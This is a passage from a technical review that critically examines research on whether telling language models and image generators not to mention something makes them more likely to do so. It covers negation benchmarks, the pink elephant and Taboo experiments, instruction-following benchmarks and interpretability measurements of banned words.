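The model had to answer "agree" or "disagree", and it answered each version 30 times. Elkins and Chun then converted the answers into endorsements of the robbery. Agreeing that the family should rob the store counts as an endorsement, and so does disagreeing that they should not. The Negation Sensitivity Index (NSI) is the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates, E, across the four wordings:

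NSI = max(E) − min(E)

A model that endorses the act equally often under every wording scores 0, and one that swings between never and always scores 1.

Four of the models were small open ones with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In the paper's often-quoted figures, they endorsed the act 24 percent of the time under "should", 77 percent under "should not" and 100 percent under compound negation. A later revision gives the last figure as "up to 100%". Each of the four scored between 0.71 and 0.89 on the index.

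The commercial models' scores varied widely. In the original version of the paper, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, level with the best of the small open models. GPT-5.2 scored 0.41, making it less steady than the older GPT-5.1. Reasoning before answering may help. Grok 4.1 scored 0.23 with reasoning and 0.48 without, but it was the only model compared both ways. Across all the models, agreement about what to do fell from 73 percent under "should" to 59 percent under "should not".

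Small differences in the index mean little, because it measures the gap between the highest and lowest of four rates, and noise tends to widen that gap. A model that endorses the act in a dilemma half the time under every wording would still score about 0.19 on average by chance, with 30 answers per wording. Averaging the answers over many dilemmas before computing the gap would shrink this error.

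### Agreement bias

The larger problem is that a high score doesn't have to come from misreading. Agreement bias, which survey researchers call acquiescence, is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some models might have this tendency, and others might have the reverse. Four invented models show how the scoring would treat them:

| Invented model | Answer to "should rob" | Answer to "should not rob" | Endorsement of robbery, first and second wording |
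|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes robbery and reads "not" | Disagree | Agree | 0%, 0% |
| Opposes robbery and ignores "not" | Disagree | Disagree | 0%, 100% |
| Disagrees with everything | Disagree | Disagree | 0%, 100% |
| Agrees with everything | Agree | Agree | 100%, 0% |

The small models Elkins and Chun tested disagreed with "should" 76 percent of the time and with "should not" 77 percent of the time, so adding "not" barely changed how often they disagreed. Because disagreeing with "should not" counts as endorsing the robbery, they appeared to endorse it more under that wording. A model that disagrees with everything would produce the same result, and so would one that opposes the robbery and ignores the "not". A model that agrees with everything would appear to endorse the robbery less under "should not".

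Individual dilemmas help to separate the two explanations. The small models agreed 52 percent of the time that the repairman should rob the store, but never agreed that he should not. If they had simply ignored the "not", the two rates would have been about the same. In another dilemma, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably holds both terrorists and civilians. The small models always agreed that he should fire and always disagreed that he should not. The original text of the paper says that they ignored the negation, but under the paper's own scoring rule, a model that read both sentences correctly and favoured firing would give the same answers.

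The results for compound negation are no clearer. In the robbery dilemma, the small models always agreed that the family should save the daughter even if it meant robbery, and almost always disagreed that the family should not save her. A parent who read both sentences carefully might well give the same answers, so they don't show that the models misread "not".

The American commercial models disagreed with "They should not rob the store" 98 percent of the time, which the scoring counts as near-unanimous support for robbery. Yet they always agreed that the family should not save the daughter if it meant robbing the store. They may sometimes have used "disagree" to express disapproval of the robbery, which the scoring would have counted as approval. That would be a failure to handle the question, but it wouldn't show that telling a model not to rob a store makes it more likely to rob it.

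The revised paper partly concedes the point. Human readers checked a sample of the responses and found that the instability was real, but that the forced choice between "agree" and "disagree" exaggerated it. The companion audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), adjusts for negated wording in the same way, so it can't show whether misreading or a lean towards "disagree" was responsible.

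*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that every model tested except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, while the people in the study did not. Rewording the question could therefore change a model's verdict even when the physical action was the same. 404 Media reports that the researchers think fine-tuning may have introduced the tendency to answer "no".

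Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for agreement bias by wording the same questions about legal texts in several ways. In English, all five chose the second of two options more often when it was the "no" answer to a yes/no question. Most of them said "no" even more often when the question began "Do you disagree". Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no" regardless of what it means.

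Braun's counts are better analysed by comparing the "yes" rates for "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", which should add up to 100 percent if a model is consistent. The rate for the second option is the wrong baseline, because answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" means choosing the first option. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to 67 percent of the "agree" questions and 59 percent of the "disagree" questions, so it must have answered "yes" to both versions of at least a quarter of them. GPT-4o's rates were 42 and 57 percent, which add up to almost exactly 100. The smaller model either leaned towards "yes" or missed the "dis-".

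The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and the wording, so researchers studying negation have to measure it on their own questions. A simple check would be to drop "agree" and "disagree" and ask the model to choose between robbing the store and leaving it alone, with the order varied. Another would be to test "They should leave the store alone", which rejects the robbery without using "not". If a model still answered "disagree", the cause would not be a misread negation.

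### From reading "not" to obeying "don't"

Even a clean result about "They should not rob the store" would be only indirect evidence about prompts, because the model is judging a sentence about somebody else and hasn't been told to do or avoid anything. Elkins and Chun didn't use a system prompt, yet they proposed that models scoring 0.50 or more should need human confirmation for every prohibition they receive. But a chatbot could disagree that hotels should never mention prices and still leave prices out when told to, or it could agree with the rule and break it.

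Failure rates from negation benchmarks are a poor estimate of how often a model misreads a system prompt. In a rough comparison, Llama 3.1 8B repeated the answer it should have avoided in 71 percent of Yoon and colleagues' cases, but Ramnauth and Scassellati's figures suggest that it misread at most about one ban in six. The tasks differ in many ways, and Yoon and colleagues deliberately used questions whose answers the model knew. Still, "don't mention" is probably much more familiar to an instruction-tuned model than "What is not the capital of Spain?"

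Misreading doesn't have to be common to cause backfire, though, if the forbidden word was unlikely to begin with. Suppose the invented hotel model mentions bedbugs in 2 percent of descriptions without a ban and in 48 percent when asked to mention them. If it treated one ban in eight as a request and obeyed the rest, it would mention bedbugs in 6 percent of descriptions, three times as often as with no ban. Misreading more than about one ban in 24 would push the rate above 2 percent, so an upper limit of one in six doesn't rule out backfire. If the model would have produced the word 90 percent of the time anyway, the same errors could hardly raise the total.

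Misreading "not" could therefore plausibly explain why prohibitions backfire in weak models, particularly when they forbid words the models would rarely have used anyway. There is less evidence for this in strong commercial models. Many of them do badly on negated questions, but these benchmarks don't measure how often they mistake "don't mention" for "mention", and the questions mostly concern answers the models were already likely to give.

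The benchmarks also can't detect the other proposed causes. "They should rob the store" and "They should not rob the store" both name the robbery, so comparing them cancels out any effect of naming it. "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't name Madrid, so it can't test that effect either. None of the researchers checked whether a negated sentence changed a model's opinions on unrelated subjects, as the persona account predicts. A model could therefore pass all these tests and still mention bedbugs because the word is in its prompt, or start disparaging universities because it was told not to be woke.

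## Experiments on telling a model to avoid a topic

In most negation benchmarks, a model judges a sentence. A more direct test is to tell the model in the system prompt not to talk about a topic, then count how often the topic comes up in conversation with and without the instruction. The best-known experiment of this kind is named after the pink elephant, an example used in the same way as Wegner's white bear.

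### The pink elephant problem

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) studied a practical version of the problem in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to British universities. It has no up-to-date information about American ones, so its operator tells it not to mention them. They call the forbidden topic the Pink Elephant and the topic the operator prefers the Grey Elephant. They write in their introduction that mentioning a topic in a prompt makes a model more likely to mention it, even when the prompt says not to.

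To test this across many subjects, the researchers had GPT-4 list about 2,500 pairs of close alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas, and checked the list by hand. An open model, StableBeluga2-70B, then wrote conversations that start with the Grey Elephant and drift until the chatbot mentions the Pink Elephant in its last reply. This produced 162,000 synthetic dialogues in 29 domains. The researchers set aside 2 percent for testing, and no pair appeared in both the test and training dialogues.

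In the test, each model wrote its own version of the last reply twice, once with a system prompt that did not mention the Pink Elephant and once with one that forbade it and asked for something related to the Grey Elephant instead. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply mentioned the Pink Elephant, directly or indirectly. To check its judgments, two of the researchers labelled 200 replies without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4 agreed with one researcher on 98.5 percent of the replies and with the other on 94.5 percent. The two researchers agreed with each other on 95.5 percent.

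| Model | Mention rate without the prohibition | Mention rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

These results don't support the general claim in the introduction. The prohibition reduced GPT-4's mentions of the topic by about 60 percent and Llama's by about a quarter. It didn't change how often OpenHermes-13B mentioned the topic, and only OpenHermes-7B, the smallest model, mentioned it more often.

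Even that rise of 0.03 is doubtful. The paper gives it a margin of 0.013, which, given its size, is probably a standard error. That would put the rise a little over two standard errors from zero. On a separate set of validation dialogues, the same model avoided the forbidden topic 65.6 percent of the time. That is a mention rate of about 0.34, close to its rate on the test dialogues without any prohibition.

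Only one of OpenHermes-13B and Llama-2-13B-Chat responded to the instruction, although both come from Llama 2, have the same number of parameters and mentioned the topic about equally often when it wasn't forbidden. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the differences between models. The most likely reason these two differed is their later training, which was not the same.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

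The system prompt also named the preferred alternative, so the experiment didn't test a bare prohibition. Naming the alternative might have helped the models by giving them something else to talk about, like the red Volkswagen in Wegner's second experiment. It might also have made the task harder, because Adidas is closely associated with Nike and models tend to drift towards things related to what is in their prompt.

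Even without a prohibition, the user in some of the test dialogues asks directly about the Pink Elephant, so a reply that ignores it would be odd. In others, the chatbot could easily avoid it. Castricato and colleagues report one average for all the dialogues. If a prohibition reduced mentions when the user had asked about the topic and increased them when the user hadn't, the average could stay flat, as it did for OpenHermes-13B. The published figures don't rule this out.

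GPT-4 may also have counted some polite refusals as failures. It was told to look for any direct or indirect mention of the forbidden topic. In the paper's own example of a good reply, the chatbot names the topic when it apologises for being unable to answer questions about American universities. If GPT-4 followed this instruction literally, it would have marked such replies as failures. A chatbot has no reason to write such a refusal unless someone has forbidden the topic, so this would make prohibitions look less effective than they were.

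The OpenHermes models also often failed by simply answering when users asked about the Pink Elephant. Sometimes they answered and then apologised, adding that they weren't allowed to discuss it.

### Direct Principle Feedback

Castricato and colleagues then trained the two OpenHermes models to obey such prohibitions. They called their method Direct Principle Feedback (DPF). It simplifies Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a model critiques and rewrites replies according to written principles, and a model or a person later ranks further replies. DPF leaves out the ranking:

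1. StableBeluga2-70B writes a dialogue in which the chatbot's last reply mentions the Pink Elephant.
2. The same model writes a critique of that reply.
3. It then revises the reply, removing the Pink Elephant and steering the conversation back to the Grey Elephant.
4. The researchers train the OpenHermes model to prefer the revised reply to the original one.

For the last step they used Direct Preference Optimization, a standard algorithm for learning from pairs of replies. For each pair, it reduces the quantity

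loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model now gives a reply, π₀ is the probability before training, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.41 with the researchers' setting of β = 0.5. They chose a fairly high β to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

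The two replies in a pair come from the same conversation and differ mainly in whether they mention the forbidden topic, which gives the model a clear signal about what to change. Two independent replies might also differ in length, tone or accuracy.

Training lowered the mention rate under the prohibition from 0.36 to 0.17 for the 7B model and from 0.34 to 0.15 for the 13B model, close to GPT-4's 0.13. Without the prohibition, the trained models still mentioned the topic at a rate of 0.34, so they hadn't become reluctant to talk about competitors in general. One pass through the training data produced most of the reduction. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

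The trained models read the same prompts as before, which still named the forbidden topic. A prohibition can therefore work even when it names the topic, and how well a model obeys depends heavily on its training. If copying does make the model more likely to mention the topic, training can at least offset much of that effect.

It is less clear how far the skill extends. The test dialogues named new topics but came from the same process as the training dialogues, and Castricato and colleagues left forbidding several entities at once, or a whole category, to future work. Pyatkin, Malik and Graf (2025) found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to the constraints in familiar benchmarks and did much worse on new kinds. Reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check helped significantly. So a developer who trains a model on one form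 of "don't mention" still has to test the other forms.

### Prohibitions without an alternative

The Taboo experiment in *Don't Say It!* comes closer to a bare prohibition. The prompt lists the forbidden words and offers no replacements. The researchers also ran a baseline prompt without the list. They used 194 Italian cards and counted a description as valid only if it avoided the forbidden words and any related forms.

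Adding the list raised the share of valid descriptions from 34.0 to 91.2 percent for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and from 24.7 to 72.2 percent for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with its reasoning turned off. These improvements are much larger than those in the pink elephant experiment, even though Gemma-3-4B is smaller than any of the models Castricato and colleagues trained. But it is newer, and it only had to avoid five words, which is easier than avoiding everything related to Nike.

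However, Taboo is a poor test for backfire. The cards forbid the words a player would most want to use, so a prohibition can greatly reduce how often they appear. The experiment also scores each description as a whole, which could hide a small rise in a word the model would hardly ever have used. It shows that prohibitions can work well on likely words, even in small models, but does not show what happens with unlikely ones.

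With reasoning turned on, 97.4 percent of gpt-oss-20b's descriptions were valid, and none used a forbidden word in its exact form. This may not show that a model can repeat forbidden words while reasoning without then using them in its answer, because the researchers used a repetition penalty in this condition only, to stop the model from getting stuck in loops. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, including, in common software, those in the prompt, so it may have suppressed the forbidden words directly. The remaining errors were all related forms of the words, which a penalty on exact tokens would often miss.

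Ramnauth and Scassellati scored how similar each answer was in meaning to the forbidden concept, to test whether models would bring up a topic without using the word for it. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, the models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Average similarity to the concept |
|---|---|
| None | 0.275 |
| Do not mention the concept | 0.284 |
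| Do not mention something unrelated | 0.299 |
| Include the concept | 0.395 |

They conclude that the prohibition left the answers closer to the forbidden concept than no instruction did. But forbidding something unrelated, such as flowers, brought the answers even closer to the original concept. Naming the concept therefore can't explain the increase, which may come from adding any prohibition.

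As with the mention rates, excluding 33 answers that broke the prohibition complicates the comparison. If those answers had the same average similarity as answers to the request, including them would raise the figure for the prohibition to about 0.293, still slightly below the unrelated one. The two would be equal if the excluded answers averaged about 0.47. That is possible, since answers that name a concept should be close to it, but even equal figures would be no sign that naming the concept in the prohibition did extra harm.

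In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) gave three older models from the FLAN family instructions with added prohibitions that should have changed nothing, such as "without generating unrelated questions". The largest model, FLAN-UL2, scored 53.1 percent on a multiple-choice exam with the plain instruction. Its average score fell to about 18 percent when the added phrase mentioned questions, but only to about 52 percent when it mentioned answers.

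Both phrases have the same form, so the noun must account for most of the difference. Eighteen percent accuracy is also worse than guessing among four options, which suggests that the model often wrote something that wasn't one of the options. It may have started writing questions, but Suzuki and colleagues measured only accuracy. They also note that FLAN's training instructions were all positive, so FLAN models had little chance to learn how to follow instructions containing "without".

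### Instruction-following benchmarks

Researchers now test models on large collections of instructions, including some prohibitions. According to *ComplexIF* (2026), the best models score almost perfectly on IFEval, an older and widely used collection, so newer benchmarks combine more constraints or spread them over a conversation. On ComplexIF, most models' pass rate with three constraints was about a third of their pass rate with one. For example, a model that followed a single constraint 41 percent of the time would follow all three about 14 percent of the time.

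System prompts often contain many more than three rules. An operator who sees a chatbot break one of twenty may blame the rule for naming the forbidden thing, when the model would have broken a positively phrased rule in the same list just as often.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) breaks down the causes of failure for 15 models told not to use a certain letter. In the table, a "real violation" means that the model attempted the task but used the letter. The totals for Gemini and DeepSeek also include a few errors involving capital letters.

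| Model | Real violation | Restated the rule | Explained why it couldn't comply | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 50 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 0 | 443 | 493 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 72 | 46 | 28 | 146 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 144 | 3 | 56 | 204 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 566 | 30 | 3 | 628 |

These are counts of failures, so they show how the models failed rather than how often. In about 90 percent of its failures, GPT-5.2 declined the task and used the letter in its explanation. In almost a third of its failures, Claude 4.7 Opus restated the rule, using the letter it was supposed to avoid. A program that only searches for the letter would count all of these as ordinary violations.

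A prohibition can backfire when the model restates it. A hotel description that ends "as requested, I have not mentioned bedbugs" contains a mention that nobody would have seen without the instruction. The model interpreted the prohibition correctly but broke it by reporting that it had complied. Researchers who count mentions need to count these cases separately, because an operator could probably prevent many of them by asking for the description and nothing else.

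A pass rate on a prohibition can't show that the prohibition backfired without a baseline like those in the pink elephant and Taboo experiments. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints from real conversations, uses models' default behaviour to filter out constraints they already follow, rather than as a baseline.

That makes sense for a test of obedience, since a model doesn't show obedience by avoiding something it would never have done. But that choice also removes prohibitions like the invented one on bedbugs, where backfire is most likely to appear.

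Constraints that go against a model's habits are harder to follow, as Rana found for single words. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models complied more than 99 percent of the time with constraints that matched their usual way of writing code, and 9.3 percentage points less often with constraints that didn't. Such a prohibition can still help even if it fails often, as with the invented ban on "Paris".

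### Image generators

Image generators have a much worse record with prohibitions than chatbots, and complaints about them often mention the pink elephant. In *Do not think about pink elephant!*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 to draw an abstract idea without a particular object, such as despair without a cat or wisdom without a shoe. The forbidden object appeared in 75.54 percent of the pictures.

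The experiment didn't include the same prompts without any mention of the object. Still, few pictures of despair contain a cat, so the baseline must be far below 75 percent for most of these pairs. This is probably backfire in the strict sense, and on a much larger scale than in any of the chatbot experiments. When the prompt also named a different object to include, the share of pictures without the forbidden object rose from 24.46 to 48.22 percent.

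In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and the image generator works from those. Ideally, the vector for "despair, not cat" would resemble the vector for "despair" minus the vector for "cat". Hwang and colleagues found that it was nearly three times as similar to the sum of the two vectors as to the difference. The generator therefore receives a strong signal for "cat" and very little to cancel it.

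Hwang and colleagues blame the architecture, arguing that attention averages information from different words and can't subtract one from another. That can't be the whole explanation, because chatbots use attention too and often obey prohibitions. Training is a more likely cause, because text encoders of this kind learn from captions, which seldom mention what isn't in a picture.

A better encoder may not be enough, however, because the image generator also has to learn what to do with "not red". *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared an older version of Stable Diffusion with a version whose encoder had special training on negation. Overall accuracy rose only from 14.5 to 14.9 percent, although the two versions also ran with slightly different settings.

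Having a language model rewrite the request before the image is generated doesn't reliably help either. DALL-E 3 worked this way. When Hwang and colleagues asked it for love without a white bear, the rewritten prompt included the phrase "without using any representations of white bears", and the picture contained a white bear. The language model could have left bears out of the prompt. Many image programs also have a separate field for unwanted content, which steers the picture away from it without relying on the generator to process a negation.

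Newer image generators still often draw what the prompt excludes. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that ask for something with prompts that rule it out, such as a road with an ambulance and a road without one. Human raters saw the excluded thing in 87.3 percent of the pictures they reviewed from two recent open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512.

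GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 on an automatic measure of how well models use negation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the negation had no effect. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about as well, and the open models averaged 0.027 on the same prompts. The score agrees only loosely with human judgments, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers. Gautam and colleagues compared prompts asking for an image "with" an object to prompts asking for one "without" it, but never tested a prompt that didn't mention the object, so they also had no baseline.

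The results for colours in NegT2IBench come closer to showing backfire. Across eleven open models and variants, pictures matched the prompt 85.0 percent of the time when it asked for one colour, as in "a red cup", and 31.3 percent of the time when it excluded one, as in "a non-red cup". Across all the colour prompts, 61 percent of the failures involved a colour the prompt had excluded. If that share also holds for simple prompts like "a non-red cup", about four in ten of the pictures made from them showed the excluded colour. A cup drawn without any instruction about colour would presumably be red much less often, but Elfatairy and colleagues leave the test that would confirm this, a plain request for a cup, to future work.

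## Measurements of a forbidden word inside the model

Hwang and colleagues explained their image generator's failures by examining the vector for the prompt. Other researchers have made similar measurements in language models. They read the forbidden word's probability before the model picks a token, follow it from layer to layer, and switch off or swap parts of the network to see what changes. If a prohibition raises a word's probability from 0.02 to 0.06, an experimenter can see the increase in the output probabilities from a single run, but would need several hundred answers in each condition to detect it by counting.

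### Semantic pressure and broken bans

The most detailed of these studies is *Semantic Gravity Wells*, in which Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each have one obvious one-word answer, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the ___". The prompts include idioms, facts, common-sense questions and invented scenes. Rana tested each prompt with and without an added sentence such as "Do not use the word 'bush' in your answer".

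A model can write the same word in several ways, for example with a capital letter or a space in front, and each version may consist of different tokens. To calculate semantic pressure, or P0, Rana therefore adds up the probabilities of all the versions without the ban:

P0 = Σ over versions s of [ p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(the word ends here) ]

The last factor excludes longer words, so "bushes" doesn't count as "bush".

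Rana then drew 16 answers to each prompt with the ban in place, 40,000 in total, and fitted a curve to the share that broke it:

p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P0)

For a word with a P0 of 0.1, the bracket is −2.67 and the curve predicts that the ban will fail about 6 percent of the time. For a P0 of 0.9, the bracket is −0.47 and the predicted failure rate is about 39 percent.

| P0 | Prompts | Observed violations | Curve at the middle of the range |
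|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% | 39% |

The curve correctly shows violations rising with P0, but the actual rise is less even. Violations hardly increase between the third range and the fourth, then double in the last. Rana also notes that individual prompts vary widely around the curve, so an operator can't predict much about a particular ban from the word's P0.

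The curve is not a reliable test for backfire. Even at a P0 of zero, it predicts violations 5 percent of the time, because a logistic curve never reaches zero. It therefore predicts that any word with a P0 below about 0.06 will appear more often with the ban than without it. That may be true of some words, but the curve would predict it even if bans never backfired.

The task also makes prohibitions unusually hard to obey. Each prompt has one good answer and the ban removes it, so the model can only obey by giving a worse one. Someone describing a hotel without mentioning bedbugs has plenty of other things to write about. These violation rates therefore probably overstate how often a ban fails in ordinary writing, at least when the banned word is a likely one.

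### The average effect of a ban

The violation rates don't say whether the ban helped, since that depends on how much the probability changed. Rana reports the change separately for prompts where the model's top answer obeyed the ban and prompts where it didn't. To get the overall effect, these two averages have to be combined in proportion to the number of prompts in each group. For words with a P0 of 0.8 or more, there were 465 prompts where the model obeyed and 438 where it didn't:

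average change = (465 · change when obeyed + 438 · change when broken) / 903

By this calculation, the ban lowered a likely word's probability by about 0.56, removing more than half of it, though the word still appeared in 44 percent of answers. For words with a P0 below 0.2, the same calculation gives no change or a very slight rise.

So the ban was highly effective where the word was most likely, and on average had no effect where the word was already unlikely. A slight rise in an unlikely word's probability could still matter, as with the invented bedbugs, and an average over a thousand words could hide many such rises if other words became less likely.

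Random variation could also explain a rise among words that start with a low probability. Almost any change to the prompt will shift some probabilities at random, and when a word starts near zero, any large shift must be upward. A probability of 0.01, for example, can fall by at most 0.01 but can rise by as much as 0.99. A ban on an unrelated word might have produced the same slight rise, but Rana didn't test one.

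If a comparison of obeyed and broken bans finds that the broken ones suppressed the word less, that result partly repeats the definition of a failure. Suppose two words both have a P0 of 0.9, and the ban lowers one to 0.7 and the other to 0.1. The first becomes a failure with a fall of 0.2, and the second a success with a fall of 0.8. Rana acknowledges this problem. The corrected paper compares only words with similar P0, which removes the differences in where the words started but does not solve this problem.

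### What happens in the late layers

Rana also tried to find where in the network the processing of obeyed bans diverges from that of broken ones. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads the list and adds to its values. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

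The logit lens applies that final step early, for example to the list after layer 15, to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27. With the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability emerges only in the late layers, which is also where the broken bans begin to differ from the obeyed ones.

Two parts of each layer could be responsible: attention and the feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Rana calculated how much each part added directly to the forbidden word's final score. For likely words in the last layer, the feed-forward network added 9.7 points when the model obeyed the ban and 12.4 when it didn't. Attention subtracted 1.2 points when the model obeyed and 0.8 when it didn't. A difference of 2.8 points would multiply the forbidden word's odds against a rival word by about 16 if the rival's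 score stayed the same.

These contributions add up to the final score, and failures are by definition the cases where that score ended up high, so some part of the network had to contribute more in them. The measurement shows where, with most of the last-layer difference in the feed-forward network. Without the ban, the two groups of prompts looked nearly identical.

Activation patching tests causes more directly. The researcher runs the model on the prompt with the ban, but replaces the residual stream at one layer with a copy saved from a run without the ban. If the forbidden word's probability changes, that part of the stream was carrying some of the ban's effect. Rana did this at the position just before the model's answer for 250 prompts, half where the model obeyed the ban and half where it broke it.

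| Layers patched | Change when the model had broken the ban | Change when it had obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | Less than 0.01 either way | Less than 0.01 either way |
| 18–19 | −0.01 to 0.00 | +0.01 to +0.03 |
| 20–23 | −0.05 to −0.14 | +0.01 to +0.06 |
| 24–25 | −0.14 to −0.15 | +0.02 to +0.07 |
| 26–27 | −0.11 to −0.14 | +0.24 to +0.38 |

Patching the early layers had no effect because later layers could still access the ban at its own position in the prompt. When the model obeyed the ban, most of the ban's effect came in the last two layers, and removing its influence there let the word return. When the model broke the ban, removing the ban's influence made the word less likely, so the ban had been raising the word's probability. That increase was in place by about layer 24.

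Layer 27 is the last layer, and only the final conversion to probabilities follows it, so replacing its output replaces the prediction. The change at that layer is therefore P0 minus P1, measured on the word's first token, and can be explained without a theory about mechanisms.

The negative numbers for broken bans also overstate how often failures involve a rise in the forbidden word's probability. Rana chose the 250 prompts evenly across the five ranges of P0, so only about a fifth of the failures in the sample involved very likely words, compared with 70 percent of all failures in the study. Failures on unlikely words are rare, and nearly all of them must involve a rise, because a word that starts below 0.2 usually has to gain probability to become the top answer.

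### Priming and the corrected figures

The first version of the paper attributed 87.5 percent of failures to priming, on the grounds that the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "do not". People still repeat that figure, but Rana has withdrawn it.

The first version never checked how often the same attention pattern occurred when the model obeyed. The corrected version did, after rerunning every experiment:

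| Pattern | Bans the model broke | Bans the model obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to the word than to "do not" | 90% | 93% |
| The ban raised the word's probability | 27% | 13% |
| Either of these | 94% | 94% |

Attention to the forbidden word was slightly more common in successes than in failures, so it can't explain the failures. This makes some sense, because a model has to read the forbidden word to know what to avoid, and the words "do not" are the same in every prompt.

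A rise in the word's probability is a better sign that the model will break the ban. Judging by the percentages, the probability rose in about 170 of the 624 failures and 240 of the 1,876 successes, or roughly 410 of the 2,500 prompts (16 percent). When the ban raised the probability, the model's top answer broke the ban 41 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent in the other prompts. The model still obeyed in most of the prompts where the probability rose, because a small rise in an unlikely word's probability seldom makes it the top answer.

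Some of the 410 may not be real rises. Rana ran the model with low numerical precision, and the same prompt could give slightly different probabilities depending on which other prompts the computer processed with it. The typical difference was 0.003, but the largest was 0.18. The count includes any rise, however small, so it must include some of this noise for words with probabilities near zero.

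The ban did not backfire in the other failures. In 40 percent of failures, it lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but the model still produced the word. In the remaining 33 percent, it lowered the probability by less than that or left it unchanged.

The missing comparison was one of several errors in the first version, which also gave the model prompts without the chat template. Without that template, an instruction-tuned model may act more like a program that continues documents, which makes this a poor way to test whether it follows instructions. The patching code also reused data that earlier patches had altered, and the measure of semantic pressure counted some versions of a word twice.

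The first version reported that attention in the last layer pushed against the forbidden word harder in failures than in successes, but was outweighed by an even stronger push toward the word from the feed-forward network. In the corrected version, attention pushes less hard in failures than in successes. The link between P0 and violations remained, with a somewhat steeper curve. That makes sense, since the link depends mainly on counting answers and not on the more delicate measurements inside the network.

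These findings all come from a single small model. Rana's advice to avoid naming the forbidden word also goes beyond the experiments, which tested no other wording.

### ReboundBench

Mann and colleagues covered more models with ReboundBench. A typical prompt asks for text about farm animals, says not to mention sheep, and continues with filler. The researchers recorded the probability that the next token would be "sheep", without letting the model write anything. The filler was 0 to 1,024 tokens long and came in three types. Semantic filler was about the topic but left out the forbidden word, syntactic filler was grammatical text with little content, and repetition restated earlier text.

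They defined two measures. The suppression score compares the word's probability with and without the ban, after the same amount of filler:

suppression score = average of [ log p(word | no ban) − log p(word | ban) ]

A negative score means backfire. The surprisal difference leaves out the prompt without a ban:

surprisal difference = log₂ p(word | ban, this much filler) − average log₂ p(word | ban, the longest filler)

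Mann and colleagues use the longest filler as a baseline because they assume the ban has worn off by then, although distance alone could make the word less likely.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose, as an invented example, that "sheep" has a probability of 0.02 with the ban and 0.04 without it straight after the instruction, and 0.0005 and 0.001 after a thousand tokens about cows. The ban halves the probability at both points, so the suppression score correctly indicates that the ban works. The surprisal difference at the start is log₂(0.02 / 0.0005), or 5.3 bits, which would count as a strong rebound in the paper.

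The paper's main results use the surprisal difference. The table gives each model's total rebound, which is the area under the positive part of this difference from the lowest amount of filler to the highest.

| Model | Semantic filler | Syntactic filler | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| LFM2-350M | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Bloom-560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
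| OPT-2.7B | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Mann and colleagues conclude that semantic filler causes the most rebound and repetition the least. That is true of the averages, but semantic filler caused the most rebound in only five of the nine models, and repetition caused the most in Bloom. They draw the same conclusion in the later conference version.

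The abstract of the original paper also says that rebound grows with longer filler. The measure almost rules this out, because it compares each result with the average after the longest filler, so average rebound at that length is zero by definition. In eight of the nine models, rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of filler lengths. The forbidden word was most likely soon after it appeared in the instruction, as one would expect from copying.

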